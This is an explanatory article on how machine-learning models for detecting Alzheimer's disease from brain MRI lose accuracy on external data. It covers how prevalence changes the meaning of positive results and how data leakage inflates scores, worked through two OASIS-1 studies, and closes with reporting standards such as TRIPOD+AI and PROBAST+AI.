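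Few studies test why performance drops, but *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline (2026)* does. Its models predicted how fast a person's cognition would decline, and were scored by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. On a dataset other than the one a model was trained on, R² fell to between 0.18 and 0.35. The study found that differences in the distribution of decline between the two datasets did not account for the fall. Models that used only the most informative inputs did about as well across datasets (0.18 to 0.34), so most of the remaining inputs did not improve predictions on a new dataset.

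The scoping review *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the AUC was lower in the external data than in the development data in eight of 11 studies, and accuracy was lower in three of six. These numbers are small. If external AUCs were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least eight of 11 would be lower about 11% of the time. The true pattern may be worse, because researchers have little incentive to publish an external test that their model failed.

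### Patients in ordinary clinics

A second research cohort still consists of volunteers, and ordinary patients can be harder to classify. In the memory-clinic test by de Vos and colleagues, the AUC was 0.94 in the research sample and 0.85 or less in Dutch clinics. Larger tests on routine data have since become possible because some hospitals link their scans to electronic health records.

*Alzheimer's AI Models Face Real World Drop* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one such test, published in *Clinical Neuroradiology*. The researchers applied two existing models, both based on the volumes of brain regions, to patients of the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust. The sample had 711 people with AD, 281 with MCI, and 255 without AD or cognitive complaints.

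| Model | Balanced accuracy, internal test | Balanced accuracy, South London | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD or control | 87.7% | 81.5% | 50% |
| AD, MCI or control | 55.3% | 54.6% | 33% |

The margin of error on the 81.5% is about three points, so the six-point drop in the first row is probably real. According to Yesil, it happened mainly because the model labelled people with a shrunken hippocampus but no Alzheimer's disease as patients. A volunteer study would screen out many of these people. The three-way model lost almost no accuracy, but it was right only slightly more than half the time to begin with.

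Larger people have larger hippocampi, so researchers often correct for head size by dividing each volume by the space inside the skull. Models that used these corrected volumes had smaller gaps between internal and external results than models that used raw volumes.

The study also compared 1.5 tesla scanners with stronger 3 tesla ones. Of 93 people, 87.1% received the same label on both. The other 12 received a different diagnosis when only the field strength changed, although Yesil describes the models as stable. That share is as large as the model's error rate in its internal test. Scanning the same people twice on one machine would show how many labels change even when the scanner stays the same.

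Routine records also include people whom research cohorts largely miss. Martin, Biondo and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroimaging‐based artificial intelligence for predicting dementia progression*, studied 1,140 people from the same London trust, all with a scan from routine care. Of these, 19.7% described themselves as Black, 11.0% as Asian and 58.4% as white. The roughly 225 Black patients are enough to measure an accuracy near 80% in this group to within about five percentage points, whereas ADNI is too small for an estimate this precise.

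A model meant for clinics can use only inputs that clinics already collect. *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction* describes a model that uses cognitive tests and grey-matter loss on MRI to predict progression from MCI. It reached 81.7% accuracy and an AUC of 0.84, and its predictions generalized to patients at memory clinics in the UK and Singapore. The cognitive tests may explain why it did better than the MRI-only forecasts that failed on AIBL.

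Cognitive tests raise a different problem when a model is used in another country, because translation and differences in schooling can change what counts as a normal score. Kannenieks, Priede and colleagues (2026), in *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, trained a model on clinical records from NACC in the United States and compared its output with clinicians' diagnoses in Latvia. In a study like this, researchers should report scores for the local healthy group before they report accuracy.

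Hospital data warehouses, which pool scans and records from many hospitals, offer the largest samples. The warehouse for the Paris region covers 39 hospitals. Researchers usually identify patients there by diagnostic codes, which hospital staff enter for administrative purposes. These codes are less precise than a research diagnosis, and the image quality varies. If people with dementia move more in the scanner, a model trained on such data could learn to recognise blur. Researchers can check for this by comparing image quality between the groups and testing the model on scans of similar quality.

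A model will make some errors no matter where researchers train it. In RSNA's *How Well Can AI-Based CAD Models Identify Alzheimer's Disease?*, Kun Zhao describes patients with Alzheimer's disease whom diagnostic models classed as healthy. Their brain scans and clinical measurements were atypical for the disease, and Zhao considers this a fundamental limit on what the models can diagnose. For example, a model that relies on atrophy can miss the disease in patients whose scans show little atrophy.

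### How often researchers run external tests

Young and colleagues found external validation in only seven (15.9%) of the 44 deep-learning studies they reviewed. Five of these were among the 27 studies with a low risk of data leakage, and two were among the 11 with a moderate risk. None of the six high-risk studies, which reported the highest accuracies (95% to 99%), had an external test. Menezes and colleagues reviewed a larger collection, in which only about 4% of studies used a separate cohort.

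Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 studies in *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* and also found that results above 99% often came from single-site data with no external validation.

Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until their answers converge. The panel agreed on eight statements about how developers should build and test these tools and how clinics should use them.

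### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

A model's positive predictive value will be lower in a clinic than in a research sample if a smaller share of the people tested have AD, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, if 100 of 1,000 people tested have AD, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will correctly identify 90 of them but also label 90 people without AD as having it, so half of its positive results will be wrong.

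In general, if *p* is the prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease, then

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right. The table shows both for the same model.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
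|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| 30% | 90% | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 90% | 96% | 75% |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 90% in every row, so neither shows the difference. The same model could help rule out AD in a general practice, where a negative result is nearly always right, and support a diagnosis in a specialist clinic, where most patients have the disease.

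Doctors can do the calculation quickly with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this model. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 before the test and 1 to 1 after it. For 90% of positive results to be right at that prevalence, a model with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of 98.9%.

Small losses of accuracy matter more when the disease is rare. If the two-way model in the South London study had equal sensitivity and specificity, about 93% of its positive results would be correct in the group it was tested on, where 74% of people had AD. In a group where 10% have AD, 33% would be correct, compared with 44% if the model had kept its internal accuracy of 87.7%.

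Forecasts have the same problem. The model tested in the UK and Singapore had a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 80.9%. If a third of people with MCI progress, 68% of its warnings would be right, but if 15% progress, only 43% would be.

Prevalence also affects how to interpret a model's output probabilities. If researchers train the model on equal numbers of patients and controls, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in a group with that mix. In a group where one person in ten has the disease, the same output means odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Multiplying the model's odds by the local odds of disease makes this correction, as long as the original outputs were accurate probabilities. Wen and colleagues warn that their networks' outputs were not.

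False positives are more serious now that patients can be given drugs that remove amyloid, such as lecanemab and donanemab. Young and colleagues note that these drugs cause abnormalities on brain scans, such as swelling or bleeding, in 10% to 40% of patients. A positive result from an MRI model should lead to an amyloid test before treatment.

### What adapting the model can recover

The simplest correction is to move the cut-off. In the example of the new hospital, every score had risen by one standard deviation. Researchers could estimate this shift by running the model on local healthy people and comparing their average score with that of the original controls. With 20 local controls, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.44 standard deviations. Even if the estimate were off by that much, balanced accuracy would be about 82%, compared with 74% at the old cut-off and 84% at a perfectly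 adjusted one. This works only if the scanner shifts patients' and controls' scores equally, and it doesn't help a model that ranks people badly.

Harmonisation removes scanner differences from the measurements before the model uses them. The simplest method subtracts each scanner's average, but this can also remove part of the disease's effect. Suppose the hippocampus averages 5 ml in patients and 7 ml in controls, and two identical scanners each examine 100 people. The first examines 80 patients and the second examines 20, so their averages are 5.4 and 6.6 ml. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between patients and controls from 2 ml to about 1.3 ml. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the scanner's effect from controls alone. The same approach works for age corrections.

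AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm harmonizes brain MRI data from different scanners* describes a more elaborate method, which predicts a scanner's effect on brain volumes from measures of image quality and then removes it. The original version weakened the signs of disease, lowering the AUC by 0.091. An expanded version, which accounts for the link between disease and image quality, lowered it by only 0.006. The expanded version also improved agreement between scanners from 0.70 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

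The average combines very different results from different scanners. Agreement was above 0.97 for scanners represented in the training data and below 0.79 for others. A hospital therefore gains much less from the method unless the training data include scans from its own machine.

Training on more varied data is another option. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* found that a network did better on unfamiliar clinical scans when its training data came from a wider range of scanners and protocols. Each cohort should contribute both patients and controls, so that recognising the cohort does not reveal the diagnosis.

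Researchers must also hold out a whole cohort for testing. The 90.6% that Diogo and colleagues reached on ADNI and OASIS-3 together doesn't show how well their model would do on a third cohort. With three cohorts, researchers can train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each has been the test set.

Retraining on local patients can correct for differences in people, labels and scanners, but it needs local diagnoses. Starting from a model trained on a large cohort can reduce the number of local people needed. The retrained model also reproduces the local clinicians' mistakes, so a higher score may partly reflect a closer match to their habits.

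Once researchers have used a cohort to move a cut-off, harmonise scans or retrain the model, that cohort is part of the training data and can't be used as an external test. They need to set aside some local patients for testing or find another cohort. The multicohort study of clinical MRI recommends testing on several external cohorts because the result from one may not hold in another.

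## Apply the checks to two studies of the same scans

Two papers from 2026 use the OASIS-1 scans and report very different results. Ahmed's *Four-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Classification from MRI Using Topological Feature Extraction* sorts images into four stages, from no dementia to moderate dementia, with an accuracy of 98.19% and an AUC of 0.9975. Sifat and colleagues separate people with dementia from those without, with an accuracy of 72.34% and an AUC of 0.778. Accuracy normally falls as classes are added, so the four-stage task should have produced the lower score.

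The two methods have little in common. Ahmed uses two-dimensional images. In each one, a program marks every pixel at or below a brightness threshold, then counts the separate patches and the holes they enclose. It repeats this as the threshold rises through the grey levels and condenses each of the two series of counts into 100 numbers. An XGBoost model then uses those 200 numbers to assign the image a stage.

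Sifat and colleagues start from the whole scan. Their software removes the skull, aligns the brain to a standard one and estimates the probability that each voxel is grey matter, white matter or fluid. Four small three-dimensional networks process the scan and the three probability maps separately, and a final stage combines their outputs into one answer per person.

### The checks side by side

| Check | Ahmed | Sifat and colleagues |
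|---|---|---|
| People | Describes all 416; does not say how many supplied the images used | The 235 with a CDR; excludes the other 181 |
| Ages | 18–96 for the whole dataset; gives none for the people used | Means of 69.1 (controls) and 76.2, 77.8 and 82.0 (CDR 0.5, 1 and 2); gives no spread |
| Labels | Four stages; calls 316 people "nondemented controls" and does not mention that 181 had no CDR | CDR of 0 against CDR above 0 |
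| Inputs | 200 numbers per image; no cognitive scores | Scan and three tissue maps; no cognitive scores |
| Split | 90% training, 10% test; does not say whether by image or by person | Five-fold cross-validation by person, with a check for overlap |
| Class sizes | 5,000 images with no dementia, 5,000 very mild, 5,002 mild, 488 moderate | 135 people without dementia, 100 with |
| Earlier work | Five published accuracies, 92.85% to 99.68% | Two subject-level studies, 63% to 66% |
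| External test | None | None |

Both studies do well on inputs, because neither gave the model a score that clinicians use for diagnosis. Neither has an external test, and both papers acknowledge that the model still needs one. The studies differ in the other rows.

### The Kaggle copy of OASIS-1

Ahmed reports three or four scans per person, or at most 1,664 scans for 416 people, but used 15,490 samples. The samples must therefore be individual slices, which the paper's description of the method confirms. Ahmed does not say how the slices were chosen or which people they came from.

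Sifat and colleagues give the likely answer, because they traced the slices in a second Kaggle copy of OASIS-1 back to individual people. That copy is much larger than the 6,400-slice collection.

| Class | People in OASIS-1 | People in the Kaggle copy | Images in the Kaggle copy | Images Ahmed used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dementia | 316 | 285 | 67,222 | 5,000 |
| Very mild | 70 | 58 | 13,725 | 5,000 |
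| Mild | 28 | 21 | 5,002 | 5,002 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 488 | 488 |
| Total | 416 | 366 | 86,437 | 15,490 |

Ahmed's totals for mild and moderate dementia match the copy exactly, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Ahmed probably used every mild and moderate image and some of the others. If so, the images come from at most 366 people, though the paper describes 416.

The copy leaves out 50 people, 19 of them patients. Sifat and colleagues suggest that whoever made it may have selected or processed the scans differently, but they could not determine why.

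All four image counts are multiples of 61, so the copy probably contains the same 61 slice positions from each of 1,417 scans, or almost four scans per person. Each person's scans come from a single session, so each slice has two or three near-duplicates in the copy, as well as neighbouring slices from the same brain.

### Unrated people and age

Only 135 people without dementia have a CDR in OASIS-1, but the Kaggle copy has 285 people in that class. At least 150 of the 285 were therefore put there without a rating. They were probably all under 60, since Jha and colleagues found complete records for all 98 older people without dementia.

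OASIS-1 has only 98 healthy people aged 60 or over, so at least 187 of the 285 must be under 60. If Ahmed drew the 5,000 healthy images evenly from the copy, at least about two-thirds of them show people under 60, while every patient is 60 or over. As the age rule for OASIS-1 shows, a model can recognise such controls without detecting dementia. Age would help much less in separating the three stages of dementia, because the average ages at a CDR of 0.5 and 1 differ by only a year and a half. Young controls alone therefore cannot explain the 98%.

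Excluding unrated people reduces the age problem in the study by Sifat and colleagues but doesn't remove it. OASIS-1 has only 98 people aged 60 or over without dementia, so at least 37 of the study's 135 rated controls must be younger.

This is enough to estimate an age-only baseline. Every patient is older than each of those 37 controls, who account for 27% of all patient-control pairs. Among people aged 60 or over, age alone has an AUC of about 0.52. The AUC of age in the whole sample is therefore about

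0.27 + 0.73 × 0.52 = 0.65

The network's 0.778 is clearly higher, so the scans probably add something. But the fair comparison is 0.65, not the 0.5 of a coin toss. Sifat and colleagues did not match the groups by age or report an age-only score.

### What Ahmed's results reveal about the split

Ahmed describes the 90:10 split as common practice for OASIS but does not give the unit. The published scores allow a partial answer because they include both accuracy and average recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy. Before the method's last step, accuracy was 97.99% and average recall was 92.80%.

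1. An average recall of 92.80% means that the four classes together fall short of 100% by 4 × 7.2 = 28.8 points.
2. Only 2.01% of all the test images were wrong.
3. Both figures can be right only if at least one class had very few test images, at most 2.01 / 28.8 = 7% of the total.
4. A tenth of 15,490 images is 1,549, so that class had at most about 108.

The moderate class is the obvious one to check. A random division by image would put about 49 of its 488 images in the test set. A subject-level split could not do this, because the images come from two people, with about 244 each. Testing on one of them would put about 244 moderate images in the test set, making up about 16% of it.

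The scores therefore suggest that images of the same patient in the moderate class were in both the training and test sets. This argument would fail if another class were tiny in the test set, and it doesn't show directly how Ahmed divided the other classes. But a single random division of all the images would explain everything the paper reports.

If the test set had the same mix of classes as the whole collection, the model correctly classified about 99% of the images in the three large classes and about 75% of those in the moderate class. Its balanced accuracy would then be about 93%, compared with the reported accuracy of 98%.

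Ahmed also used the test set to choose how many of the 200 numbers to keep. The paper's algorithm retrains the model for each candidate subset, scores it on the test images and keeps the best-scoring subset. This is a form of leakage. It raised accuracy only from 97.99% to 98.19%, or about three images, but it added 1.5 points, or about 24 images, for a version of the model that used only the counts of holes.

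### What the gap between 98% and 72% shows

Comparing the two scores does not show which method is better, because one is the share of images classified correctly and the other is the share of people. The studies also differ in the number of classes, the people included, the ages of the controls and, almost certainly, how they split the data.

The best evidence about the gap is an experiment by Sifat and colleagues on the Kaggle copy. When they replaced a slice-level split with a subject-level one, a two-dimensional model's accuracy fell from 99.19% to 79.25%. Ahmed's 98.19%, on what appear to be the same images, is close to the slice-level figure. It is therefore about what an ordinary model scores when its training data includes scans from the people it is tested on, and is not an estimate of accuracy on new people.

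Topological features may still be useful, since these papers don't show how Ahmed's model would do under a subject-level split. Testing this would take little computation, because Ahmed reports that training takes seconds on a laptop once the features have been calculated. Researchers could calculate the 200 numbers for slices from the 235 rated people, reuse the five folds of Sifat and colleagues, average each person's predictions and compare both models on the same people.

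The 72% result also doesn't establish what accuracy is possible on OASIS-1. Sifat and colleagues call their network lightweight and their result a benchmark, not evidence that the model is ready for clinics. The network gave 170 correct answers out of 235, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 66% to 78%. Always answering "no dementia" would be 57% accurate. The researchers also report that the network missed patients more often than it mislabelled controls, but they give neither sensitivity nor specificity, so readers can't calculate its balanced accuracy.

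The 79.25% from the same paper is probably less impressive than the 72.34%, even though it is higher, because labelling everyone in the Kaggle copy healthy would be right for about 78%. The model had learned something, since its macro-F1 score across the four classes was 0.435, while labelling everyone healthy would score about 0.22. But it did poorly on very mild and mild dementia.

Sifat and colleagues also offer heat maps as evidence. In the whole-scan network, the areas that most influenced the output were near the medial temporal lobe and the ventricles, where Alzheimer's disease causes visible changes. In the slice models, they were near the edges of the image. This plausibly suggests that the two kinds of model used different information, but the evidence is weak because the paper shows only single examples.

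### How the papers compare themselves with earlier work

Ahmed's table of earlier results mixes OASIS-1, OASIS-3 and a Kaggle dataset, with splits ranging from 70:30 to 90:10. It doesn't give the number of people or show whether the data were split by person or by image. One network in the table scored 99.68% on Kaggle images, higher than Ahmed's model, so the paper's claim to outperform or match earlier methods isn't true of every result listed. The closest other result is 98.00%, which differs from Ahmed's by about three images in a test set of this size.

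Sifat and colleagues include only subject-level studies and warn that the rows of their table are not directly comparable, but one entry is misleading. It gives the sample of Tufail and colleagues as all 416 people, when the listed accuracies of 63% to 65% came from 90 patients and 90 controls with the same mean age. That was a harder test than one with 37 or more younger controls. In the other comparison, with the roughly 66% that Yagis and colleagues reported on 200 people, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

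### What readers can settle from each paper

The paper by Sifat and colleagues has enough information for most of the checks. It reports the number of people in each class, the exclusion rule, the average ages, the source of the labels and the unit of the split. The main gaps are the spread of ages and the two kinds of error.

Ahmed's paper answers fewer questions. It makes clear that the model received only images, that the test set influenced the choice of features and that there was no external test. It does not report who the people were, their ages, how unrated controls were treated or the unit of the split. Readers can tentatively answer some of these questions only because another team documented the Kaggle copy.

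### Standards for reporting and appraisal

Three recent standards cover the missing information. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI are checklists for authors, and PROBAST+AI is a set of questions for people judging a finished study.

In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) list 27 items that any study of a medical prediction model should report, whether it uses machine learning or older statistical methods. They stress that the list does not measure quality. A paper can follow the checklist by clearly reporting a slice-level split and still have a worthless result.

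*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that compare an AI system's output with an accepted diagnosis. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* gives the wording of these items.

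*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. The separation matters because a score can be trustworthy or inflated however well or poorly the model was built. The table lists the questions relevant to the checks where the two OASIS-1 papers differ most, with question numbers in brackets.

| | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | PROBAST+AI |
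|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of people | Data source and how representative it is (5a); eligibility criteria (6b); flow of participants (20a) | Exclusions of people and of data, in the order applied (7); whether the series was consecutive, random or one of convenience (10); severity of disease (26a) | Did the inclusions and exclusions give a representative dataset? (1.3) |
| Quality of labels | How and when the outcome was assessed (8a); assessors' qualifications (8b); blinding (8c) | Who annotated the data, and their experience (12); the reference diagnosis and the reason for choosing it (16a, 16b) | Was the outcome defined appropriately (3.1), in a similar way for everyone (3.2) and without knowledge of the inputs (3.3)? |
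| Division of data | Whether and how the data were divided (12a); number of participants in each analysis (21) | Sizes of the training, validation, test and external sets (15b); how an external set differs (29) | Is there evidence that data leakage was avoided? (4.5) |

TRIPOD+AI's item on dividing the data does not explicitly require an author to state the unit of division. The item on numbers would still expose the problem, because an author would have to count the people in the test set to report how many there are.

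Assessors using PROBAST+AI answer each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", then rate the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear. "No information" is the right answer when a paper doesn't give the relevant detail, so missing detail does not automatically count as an error. A single "no" does not automatically make the whole area high risk either.

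The study by Sifat and colleagues passes the leakage check because they split the data by person and checked for overlap. It also passes the check for consistent labels, since everyone has a CDR. Its confidence interval is wide, which Moons and colleagues call imprecision, not bias.

For Ahmed's study, the paper alone would justify "no information" on the unit of the split. Its features were chosen on the test set, which is enough for "probably no" on leakage, and the calculation above supports the same answer. If the images come from the Kaggle copy, the answer on consistent labels is also "probably no", because some healthy people had a clinical rating and others had none. Neither paper reports whether the clinicians knew the scan results when they rated people.

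### Whether studies follow the standards

The evidence is indirect, because most of the Alzheimer's papers that reviewers have examined are older than the standards.

Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, used the original PROBAST to appraise 62 studies that predicted progression from MCI to dementia. No model had both a low risk of bias and an external validation. Only 15 studies tested a model on another cohort, and 55 used ADNI. Just 38 stated the criteria they used to diagnose dementia. The review excluded studies with fewer than 100 people or no internal validation, so the wider literature is probably worse.

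*A critical review and classification of dementia risk assessment tools* rated the risk of bias as high in 41 of 49 studies and low in five. Most of the problems were in the analysis, such as leaving participants out of the final calculation or failing to allow for overfitting, rather than in the choice of participants or the diagnosis.

Deep-learning studies of diagnosis have similar gaps. Young and colleagues found that 35 of their 44 studies did not control for confounders such as age, sex or scanner. Only two split the data by subject, tested on external data and controlled for confounders. Deenadayalan and colleagues list leakage control as "Not stated" for every earlier four-class MRI study in their table.

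*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* directly measured adherence to TRIPOD+AI, though for a different disease. It found that 22.7% of the machine-learning studies fully reported their data source, compared with 90.3% of the studies judged by the older TRIPOD checklist. Part of that gap may arise because TRIPOD+AI also asks authors to justify the data and say how representative they are. No study in either group justified its sample size.

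*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for comparing how fully different fields report their prediction models, and reviewers can now apply it to Alzheimer's papers.
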